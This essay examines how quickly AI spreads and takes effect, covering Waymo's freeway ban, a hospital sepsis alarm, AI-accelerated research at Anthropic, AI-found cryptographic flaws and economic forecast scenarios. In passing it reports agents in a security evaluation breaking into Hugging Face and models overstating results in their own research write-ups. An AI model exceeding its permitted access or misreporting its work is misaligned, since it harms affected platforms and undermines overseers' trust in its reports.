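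On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of the cars had entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and similar incursions had happened before despite corrections. On Highway 280 in San Francisco, another tried to pass highway patrol cars during a traffic break, in which officers hold back the vehicles behind them to clear the road ahead. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the construction zone. To return to the freeways, Waymo has to prove that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complicated conditions.

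The order covered only California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides everywhere else (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The other areas affected were Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, 2026) reports that one of the two recalls did not yet have a fix.

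When a human driver ignores the cones at a roadworks, the police can punish that driver without restricting others. All of Waymo's cars run on its driving software, so a fault in one is a reason to doubt all of them, and a regulator can bar the whole fleet from a kind of road with one order. Regulators can issue such an order in days, but collecting the evidence needed to lift it may take months. Phone makers and chatbot companies have rarely faced comparable orders.

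### The argument that consequential uses spread over decades

Driverless cars are a main example in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the best-known case for expecting AI to spread slowly. In it, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its economic and social effects to take decades. They treat invention, product development, adoption and diffusion as separate stages, and argue that AI does good or harm only once people deploy it, so a sudden advance in the laboratory need not cause a sudden change outside it.

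They argue that AI development is slower where errors do serious harm. Developers improve a system by trying it, seeing where it fails and trying again. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, did this in hours because a lost game harms nobody. Driverless cars took over two decades because each round of driving could be only somewhat larger or harder than the last. Complex models are also difficult to test, since nobody can foresee every condition in which people will use them. Regulation makes developers more cautious still. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) supervises medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act puts strict requirements on high-risk systems. Regulators also add rules when new dangers appear. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, they introduced circuit breakers that halt trading.

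Narayanan and Kapoor support this with an earlier study of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on statistical methods that are decades old. Newer techniques were rare, and none used transformers, the type of model behind chatbots.

The evidence problem can be put into numbers. Suppose human drivers have $\lambda$ crashes of some kind per million miles. If a driverless car is no safer than they are, the chance that it drives $m$ million miles without such a crash is $e^{-\lambda m}$. To be 95% confident that the car is safer, a regulator needs that chance to be below 5%, which means

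$$m > \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

The table applies this to the human rates in Waymo's comparison and to the national road death rate of about 1.3 per 100 million miles. It assumes each car drives 150 miles a day.

| Outcome | Miles needed with no such crash | With 100 cars | With 3,700 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.8 million | 2 months | 2 days |
| Serious injury or death | 14 million | 2.6 years | 4 weeks |
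| Death | 230 million | 42 years | 14 months |

A single crash would raise the number of miles needed. Driverless cars are an example of the loop that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A small fleet cannot prove that it rarely kills people, and without that proof a cautious company or regulator will not allow a large one. Better AI only partly solves this, because even a perfect driver has to cover the miles to prove it is safe.

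By the same arithmetic, the delay shrinks as the fleet grows. Waymo can now collect as much evidence on serious injuries in a month as it once could in years. But part of the delay starts over whenever conditions change, because 271 million miles, mostly on dry city streets, provide little evidence about safety in snow or freeway construction zones.

### The sepsis alarm

Narayanan and Kapoor's main medical example is a tool that read each patient's record and raised an alarm if sepsis seemed likely. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. The tool came from Epic, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals.

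Epic's sepsis model looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One reason was that the records used to build it included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so a prescription is an excellent sign of sepsis in old records. On a ward, an alarm based on the prescription gives doctors no new information. The model was least useful for the patients who needed it most, those nobody had suspected of having sepsis.

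False alarms were also a problem. Bjarnason's *AI in healthcare* quotes a chief medical information officer who estimated about 30 false alarms for each true one. If a hospital has 70 sepsis cases and the tool finds a third of them, that is 23 useful alarms and about 700 useless ones. Staff who receive that many have good reason to stop reacting. The tool became helpful there only after the hospital system sent the alarms to a dedicated team, which decided when to alert the ward. The team was a complementary investment, as new factory buildings were for electric motors.

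The case supports the claim that good test results are a poor guide to safety in use, but it gives much less support to the claim of slow diffusion. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that 170 hospitals and care providers had adopted the tool since 2017. It did not need FDA review, and no central system monitored how well it worked at different sites. Many hospitals had therefore installed it before independent researchers showed how poorly it performed. Evidence accumulated slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, but hospitals did not wait for it before adopting the tool.

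Failures are easier to see in driverless cars than in hospital software. Bystanders film a Waymo that drives into a construction zone, but when a hospital alarm fails to go off, the patient's decline looks like ordinary illness, and somebody has to compare thousands of records to find the fault.

### Will competition wear caution down?

Newman reads the whole argument as depending on a prediction that there is no quick route to AI general and capable enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies. In his reading, it also depends on people choosing to stay cautious when capable AI makes caution a disadvantage. He suggests that careful adopters might lose out to early ones, such as small start-ups, countries with little regulation, or companies that ignore the rules as Uber ignored taxi laws.

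Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such races happen. In their account, the races in steamboats, mining and meatpacking each ended when regulation made companies pay for the harm they caused. They think driverless cars show that the market can also reward safety. Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Uber later sold the unit. General Motors' Cruise expanded aggressively and lost its California permit in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors then closed the service. Waymo, which was more careful, now leads.

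Four companies, counting Tesla, are a small sample, and Waymo also had a very rich parent, but the record still clearly favours caution. Regulators contributed to this result, since losing its permit was a large part of why Cruise fell behind. The record is therefore good evidence that caution benefits companies where a regulator can see the harm and withdraw permission, but weak evidence about areas where regulators can do neither. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves treat social media as such an area. Researchers still dispute how much harm its recommendation algorithms do, competition pushed companies towards more aggressive ones, and regulators were slow to act.

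### Medical and legal questions that nobody approves

Patients already ask chatbots medical questions, and doctors and lawyers can ask chatbots about a case. If these uses count as consequential, not all consequential uses spread slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that headline figures mix serious uses with routine ones. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors reported using AI, but that includes transcribing dictated notes. About 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this use sensible because even unreliable AI can catch errors, and they point to malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation as checks on reckless uses.

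This is a good answer about doctors, at least for 2024. It is weaker for lawyers, since the professional code did not stop Sullivan & Cromwell from filing a motion with invented citations, though it did give the firm's opponents a way to object. It hardly applies to patients who consult chatbots themselves. Malpractice law binds doctors, so someone who stays home because a chatbot reassured them has no doctor to hold responsible, and probably nobody records the case. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own comparison, this use is more like social media than transport.

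The reply also risks being circular. If every use that spreads quickly is later judged mundane, no evidence could count against the claim that consequential uses spread slowly. To test the claim, someone would have to list the consequential uses before measuring how fast each one spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to accepting this in the original essay, where they concede that regulation could fail if adoption were too fast for regulators to act in time, and name the adoption rate of new applications as a key thing to watch.

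Other critics accept that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical fields but reject the reassuring conclusion about AI as a whole. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) takes this position, as do the forecasters who expect AI to progress first in the laboratories.

### Years to a first service, or years to a large share

A technology can be slow to become available or slow to reach most people. Driverless cars were slow to become available, since Google's project took 11 years to launch a public service and the research behind it went back much further. How long they will take to reach most people is still uncertain.

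Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2023. Waymo now drives about 200 million miles a year, or one mile for every 16,000 in that total. The table shows how long Waymo would take to reach a larger share if its mileage doubled every five months, as its rides did from 2023 to 2025, or every 19 months, as they have since.

| Share of American driving | Growth needed | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 19 months |
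|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,600-fold | 4 years | 17 years |
| 50% | 8,000-fold | 5 years | 21 years |

The faster column is not believable. Covering a tenth of American driving would take nearly six million robotaxis, each driving 150 miles a day, and considerably more if half their miles were empty. Americans buy roughly 16 million new vehicles a year. Waymo would have to grow from a few thousand cars to millions in about four years and gather new safety evidence for each city and type of road. Rival companies would add cars, but they would also need factories and safety evidence.

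Car owners also resemble the factory owners who kept their steam engines. Drivers have already paid for their cars, so they will compare the price of a robotaxi ride with little more than the cost of fuel. Many people will therefore try a robotaxi years before they give up driving, and most of the switch will happen as their cars wear out. Electricity is a better guide here than the smartphone, even though ordering a ride takes only an app.

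## Uses that matter before they spread: AI research and computer security

Waymo can prevent crashes only on the miles its cars drive, so its effect on road deaths grows with its share of driving. People who compare AI to smartphones or to electricity disagree about how fast a technology spreads and how long adopters wait for the benefit, but both groups assume that a technology with few users has little effect. Bick and colleagues build the same assumption into their productivity formula, which multiplies each task's gain by the share of workers who use AI for it.

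Suppose an AI company has 5,000 employees in a national workforce of 160 million, and AI makes each of them ten times as productive. The formula gives a national gain of about 0.03%. But if those employees use their extra productivity to build better AI, which then reaches a billion chatbot users overnight, the formula misses most of the effect. It also doesn't account for a single person who uses AI to break into a bank.

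### AI companies as their own first customers

Internal deployment is an AI company's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, in its own work. It avoids almost all the obstacles that slow adoption at other firms. The company has no contract to negotiate, its staff built the tool, and they can use a new model to help develop its successor as soon as training ends.

Anthropic says its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, works from this figure and finds that, if each line is as good as before, every economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree. Demirer and colleagues' GitHub data give reason for doubt, because a 17-fold rise in lines of code there produced only 1.3 times as many releases.

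METR has a more direct measurement. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Their main measure was an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks, and they compared how fast it rose before and after October 2025.

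In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the conclusion is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind it:

| Calculation | Speed relative to the earlier period |
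|---|---|
| Main benchmark estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the last row. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

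Whether the acceleration is visible also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump and no lasting change of pace. The acceleration is clear once unreleased models are included, so outsiders could not have measured it by testing the products on sale.

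### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this figure very uncertain. Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a larger part in late 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models does not explain the change.

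Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its conclusions and disclose which ones depended on redacted material. It received free use of Anthropic's models but no other payment from the company.

If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so the growth rates of the two add up:

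$$g = g_{\text{compute}} + g_{\text{software}}.$$

If compute and software each contributed half of past growth, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate with compute growing no faster than before, since $0.5 + 3 \times 0.5 = 2$. If software contributed two thirds, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, and software progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling that progress with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour. She also expects ideas to get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so her estimate is roughly tenfold, with a wide margin of error. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold. This is weak support for her estimate, because programmers in METR's first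 experiment felt faster with AI when they were actually slower.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts the 80%. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, which is separate from the compute it uses to train its main models. One version of his model makes software progress proportional to

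$$(\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}.$$

If AI quadruples the labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up 2.1 times. If the company also quadruples research compute, progress speeds up four times. Once Tadepalli allows for the added compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Separating the two effects matters to a forecaster, although AI may have caused the extra spending too. If Tadepalli is right, a shortage of chips would slow AI research even if the models kept improving.

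### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a doubling. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed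 Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic warned in its share offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It announced in an amended filing on 10 November that it had done so. It cited its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones.

A threshold that takes expectations into account is sensible when the next model is only months away, because waiting for proof would mean acting too late, but it is hard for outsiders to check. The company also had mixed incentives, since evidence of rapid progress attracts investors while crossing a safety threshold brings obligations.

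### Two less impressive results

By contrast, Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

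Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, has since sounded less sure. In late November he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether a model can make a research discovery by itself. People had recently invented a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye asked models that had never seen the technique to invent something as good, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' own write-ups overstated these results. Two newer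 models, which already knew about the technique, did better but did not fully match it.

The test is harsh in that Epoch AI chose a human method that had worked, and most researchers trying to invent one would also fail. The test also covers only one method, so a model that did badly here might do better on another.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* distinguishes tasks where success is easy to verify, on which agents now make progress, from research that has no such test.

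These findings are compatible with METR's, because helping a team is easier than replacing it. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, two for choosing an idea and eight for writing code and running experiments. If AI cuts the eight weeks to three, the project takes five weeks and the team works twice as fast. The same AI would still fail Epoch AI's test if it could not choose a good idea.

Google DeepMind's result is harder to reconcile with METR's, since both concern whole companies. The two indexes may measure different things. Anthropic may also have used its models more, which would fit the lower figure METR gets when it includes every developer. And when a model scores above the trend, researchers have little data for judging whether AI or extra computing power is responsible. That judgement may get harder, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant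 model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming more difficult to measure. On present evidence, a real speed-up at Anthropic is likely, but its size is uncertain and it does not extend to research without people.

Internal deployment speeds up invention, one of the four stages of a technology's spread. It does not make hospitals or banks reorganise any faster, so the economic gains could still arrive slowly. But AI can now have effects from inside the laboratory before anyone buys the product, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor's account tends to assume. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, even though the agents had no customers. Cotra nonetheless considers METR's report a much stronger reason to revise one's view of AI risk than that attack.

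### One researcher and one model

Computer security is the other field where a few users can matter a great deal. Software relies on digital signatures to check that a message or update comes from its supposed sender. Future quantum computers could break the signatures in use today, so the American standards agency NIST has been reviewing replacements. One candidate was HAWK, which had survived two years of expert review. Its designers include researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch research institute CWI, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

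On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. One researcher worked with Claude Mythos Preview, which the public could not use. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that the model took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The researcher mainly managed the project and checked computations, and supplied little cryptographic expertise.

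Halving a scheme's key strength makes it far more than twice as easy to break. Breaking a 128-bit scheme takes about $2^{128}$ steps, which would take a machine that performs a trillion steps a second around ten billion billion years. The same machine would break a 64-bit scheme in about seven months.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). They could act so fast because nobody had deployed it. If banks, browser makers and phone makers had already built HAWK into their products, each would have had to replace it.

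### Why repair needs diffusion

An attacker needs one capable tool and one vulnerable target, while defenders have to repair every copy of the faulty software. Whoever runs each copy usually has to install the fix, so repair follows an adoption curve, and attackers can keep exploiting the copies that are slowest to be fixed.

If 10,000 organisations run the same faulty program and half of those still exposed install the fix each week, 94% are safe after four weeks. That would be very fast uptake for any other technology, but 625 organisations are still open to attack, and 39 still are after eight weeks. Real fixes often spread more slowly, such as the iPhone updates that take five months to reach 70% of phones.

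Depth matters too. A hospital that has repaired 99% of its 2,000 computers still has 20 through which somebody could get in.

Operators also have a good reason to delay security fixes, because a fix installed in haste can break things. Suppose installing a fix at once carries a 1% chance of an outage costing $5 million, an average cost of $50,000. Waiting a week lets others discover the faults but carries a 0.1% chance of a break-in costing $20 million, an average of $20,000, so the operator should wait. If AI makes break-ins five times as likely, waiting costs $100,000 on average and the operator should install the fix immediately. If 10,000 organisations do this, about 100 of them will suffer an outage.

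Something like this may have happened in November 2026. The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) describes a week of failures at Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA). In the same week, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies found no evidence that the failures were connected or that an attack caused them, and Microsoft denied that AI was behind its own. But organisations have been rushing to repair flaws that AI has found, and the US director of national intelligence blamed such repairs for the NSA's outage. One confirmed case out of five is weak evidence for a general pattern, but it does show that rushed repairs can cause outages.

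Electricity is the better comparison for the defenders, who have old equipment and reasons to delay. Neither comparison describes the attacker.

### Attackers have limits, and defenders have the tools too

HAWK also supports the other side of the argument. The people who found the weakness wanted to fix it, and they found it before anyone relied on the scheme. The Quantum Insider notes that NIST's review exists to expose such weaknesses, and that researchers once broke another candidate completely in about an hour on a laptop. Looking for flaws takes a defender no more effort than an attacker, and one defender's discovery can help everybody because only the repair has to spread.

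The company that runs a web service can fix a flaw for every customer at once, just as OpenAI can replace the model behind ChatGPT. The asymmetry is much worse for software that hospitals, factories or water companies run on their own machines.

Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack. A thief still has to pick a target, get in unnoticed, turn the access into money and avoid arrest. Many flaws also have no practical use. For example, Anthropic's second July result was a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for keeping data secret, and it does not threaten anyone using the full version. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) warns that the two findings differ greatly in quality.

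The figures so far support this reply. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites Epoch AI data showing that the number of cyber incidents has stayed flat since the release of Claude Fable 5. This is reassuring about ordinary crime, which depends on how widely criminals adopt the tools. It is less reassuring about rare disasters, because one very damaging attack would hardly change the count. Recent counts may also be incomplete, because victims can take months to discover or disclose a break-in.

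My own reading would be that the

 asymmetry is real but narrower than "one attacker beats every defender". It is greatest in the months after somebody finds a flaw, on machines that nobody updates centrally.

### When the seller decides to wait

The smartphone and electricity comparisons both assume that companies want to sell as soon as they have something that works. Kohli and colleagues found firms that held back inventions to protect their existing products, but those inventions mostly sat unused. An AI company can use a model every day while withholding it from the public. The model's diffusion lag then depends partly on the company's judgement about safety, and no adoption curve can predict how long that part will last.

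Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reports that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the strongest can be released safely. Some staff want to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and the Hugging Face break-in strongly supports that view.

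In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower progress so that work on safety could keep up. He followed it in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes legislation and sets out what Anthropic is doing by itself. It has

- delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment;
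- paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve;
- promised, as an experiment, not to use any new frontier model for research on AI capabilities during the first 14 days after training.

The pause on releases keeps a powerful tool away from attackers and gives defenders time to fix the flaws the model finds, but competitors limit how much time. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters, matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on cybersecurity. If software makers needed a month to write a fix, operators would have roughly five months to install it. At the pace of iPhone updates, about 30% of operators would still be exposed at the end of that period.

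A pause on releases does not slow internal deployment, and might even speed it up, because chips that would have served customers can be used for research. The public sees no progress until the company releases the model, and then sees a sudden jump. A forecaster who dates AI's abilities from product launches will be late by however long the company waited.

The training delay slows research, but probably not by much. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial, given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay, and its competitors have not stopped.

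Only the 14-day rule applies directly to internal use. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers it hopelessly short. If six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous systems, as he supposes, the rule would add a total of 84 days. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China because the American lead is much shorter. Amodei rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. His proposed legislation would instead set speed limits on self-improvement and place outside evaluators inside the companies, where they could see models that no customer has used.

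## How forecasters turn a past technology into a date

Every forecast of AI's effect on the economy needs an estimate of what share of suitable work people will give to AI each year. Laboratory tests can't provide this estimate, so forecasters mostly base it, directly or loosely, on earlier technologies. Their results therefore depend on whether they use the smartphone or electricity as a guide.

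### The adoption term

The economist Daron Acemoglu set the pattern in a 2024 paper, and many others have since used his method. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, trace it to a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. If the cost of some activity falls a little, productivity in the whole economy rises by that saving multiplied by the activity's share of spending. For AI this becomes

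$$\text{gain}(t) = \text{share of tasks affected} \times \text{saving per task} \times \text{adoption}(t).$$

Bick and colleagues' productivity formula is the same calculation done task by task. The first two terms describe what AI can do. Adoption here means the fraction of suitable work for which people use AI.

Suppose the first two terms multiply to 10%, so that AI raises output by a tenth once people use it wherever it fits. Let adoption follow a logistic S-curve that takes $T$ years to climb from 10% to 90%. The curve is steepest at the halfway point, where adoption rises by $\ln 81 / 4T$ a year, so the largest addition to yearly growth is

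$$10 \times \frac{\ln 81}{4T} \approx \frac{11}{T} \text{ percentage points.}$$

At its peak, the gain in growth is about 1.4 percentage points if the climb takes 8 years, but about 0.37 points if it takes 30 years, which would be hard to notice in national statistics.

Forecasters can use past technologies to estimate $T$, the time adoption takes to rise from 10% to 90%. On a logistic curve, $T$ is 3.2 times as long as the rise from 35% to 68%. That shorter rise took about four years for smartphones among American adults, nine years for electricity in American homes, and about twelve years for electric motors in American factories.

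| Years from 10% to 90% | Past technology with a similar pace | Largest addition to yearly growth | Extra output ten years after the 10% mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none of these | 1.4 points | 8.6% |
| 13 | smartphones | 0.85 points | 6.7% |
| 30 | electricity in homes | 0.37 points | 2.2% |
| 38 | electric motors in factories | 0.29 points | 1.6% |

All four rows end with the same 10% gain. Two forecasters who agree about what AI can do could still publish ten-year figures that differ fourfold, because one based the timing on smartphones and the other on the electrification of factories.

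The smartphone row also relies on surveys that count owners, but the formula needs the share of work. Workers who use AI do so for only a small part of their week, so putting a user adoption curve into the formula would overstate the gain several times over.

Acemoglu's estimate and the OECD's estimates are at the low end of published forecasts. The OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief borrow their adoption paths from earlier technologies. In 2023, banks and consultancies forecast much larger gains, in one well-known case roughly 1.5 extra percentage points of productivity growth a year. Epoch AI's GATE model is at the high end. It combines a forecast of AI's capabilities with a model of how automation changes the economy, so its results depend mainly on when AI becomes able to do the work.

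### Anthropic's three scenarios

In a paper for Anthropic's research institute, Korinek and colleagues cover nearly this whole range with one model. They give three scenarios for the start of 2030 but don't assign them probabilities.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
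| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | about 120% |
| Output compared with a world without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth in output over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment among office, sales, professional and managerial workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

For the substantial scenario, the formula gives $0.6 \times 0.30 \times 0.40 \times 0.45 = 0.032$, a productivity gain of about 3%. The 0.45 is the 57% gain expressed as a logarithm. The formula includes labour's share of national income, 0.6, because Korinek and colleagues measure tasks by the wages people earn for them.

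The product of the other three terms is 20 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. Adoption is 3 times as high, the gain per task is about 2.7 times as large, and the share of tasks is 2.5 times as large. Adoption therefore contributes slightly more to the difference than either assumption about what AI can do.

All three scenarios start from 10% adoption in mid-2026. Korinek and colleagues chose the 2030 values themselves rather than deriving them from a past technology, though they mention Griliches on corn and David on electric motors as reasons to expect slow diffusion. Extending the curves still lets us compare each scenario with past technologies. Adoption would climb from 10% to 90% in about 19 years in the modest scenario, nine in the substantial one and six in the extreme one.

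Even the modest scenario has AI spreading much faster than electricity did, and the substantial one has it spreading faster than the smartphone did. If adoption kept pace with electricity in homes, it would reach about 16% by 2030, and the productivity gain in the substantial scenario would fall from 3.2% to 1.3%. At the smartphone's pace, adoption would reach 27% and the gain would be 2.2%. Anthropic's summary for the public, *What will our economic future look like?*, likens the modest scenario to the internet and puts the substantial one above the internet or the railroad. But those comparisons describe the size of the effect, and adoption in the scenarios is much faster than the railroad comparison might suggest.

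In the substantial scenario, output rises by 8.3%, far more than the 3% productivity gain. Most of the difference comes from capital, such as data centres, because firms need more of it when AI takes over work that people did. The capital stock ends up nearly 14% larger, which adds more than five points to output. Korinek and colleagues let capital grow faster than five years of saving at historical rates would allow, because they argue that companies can raise money for computing worldwide and build it in a year or two. Assuming slower capital growth would lower the output estimate, even with the same assumptions about AI and its adoption.

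The starting point may also be too low. If AI affects 14% of tasks and people use it for a tenth of that work, it contributes to 1.4% of the economy's work, and the modest scenario raises this to only 4% by 2030. In Bick and colleagues' survey of workers, AI already assists 6.3% of work hours. The measures differ, since an hour that includes some AI use also includes ordinary work, and Korinek and colleagues deliberately count cautiously. But workers report saving 2.2% of hours, which, multiplied by labour's share of income, would make productivity about 1.3% higher today, compared with only 0.7% in 2030 in the modest scenario. Either workers greatly overestimate what they save, which the executives' answers make plausible, or AI's effect is already larger than the modest scenario projects for 2030.

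Adoption data should show which scenario is closest before output data do, because nearly all of the divergence in output comes after 2027. On the three curves, adoption would reach about 12%, 16% or 19% by the middle of 2027.

Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and asked them, of the tasks AI can do, what share people will actually use it for at work in 2030. The median answer was 40%, and the middle half of answers ran from 22% to 61%, almost exactly the range from the modest scenario to the extreme one.

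### Productivity for what?

Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, objects to the whole approach in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). Almost all economic studies of AI, including Anthropic's, estimate how much more people could produce, and few examine what people would want the extra output for. In her view, growth comes from meeting needs people still have, so a problem stops contributing to growth once technology has fully solved it. Between the mid-nineteenth and late twentieth centuries, the work needed to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from three hours to under half a second. Electricity generation is now about 2% of British output, and printing 0.5%.

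The model already includes part of this argument. Korinek and colleagues assume that when a task becomes 10% cheaper, people buy only about 5% more of it, so its share of spending shrinks, as electricity's did. Electricity's small share today doesn't rule out a temporary surge in growth. American factories raised their productivity by more than 5% a year in the 1920s, although energy was a minor cost. In the formula, too, extra growth lasts only while adoption is rising.

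Coyle's point about demand is harder to answer. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out how job losses can reduce spending and so cause further job losses. This omission matters little in the modest scenario. In the extreme one, nearly a fifth of office and professional workers are unemployed, and it is hard to believe that businesses could sell a third more output without large transfers of income. The 15.4% is best read as what the economy could produce if there were enough demand.

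### Forecasts that need no adoption curve

Other forecasters get their dates without asking how many people use AI. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding at a leading company and then improves itself to superintelligence, or abilities far beyond those of people, during 2027. They thought 2027 was the most likely year when they published it, though their median dates were somewhat later. In the scenario, AI personal assistants struggle to find wide use in 2025, while coding and research agents transform their professions out of public view. The slow uptake of assistants doesn't delay superintelligence, because its date depends on how much AI speeds up research inside the company.

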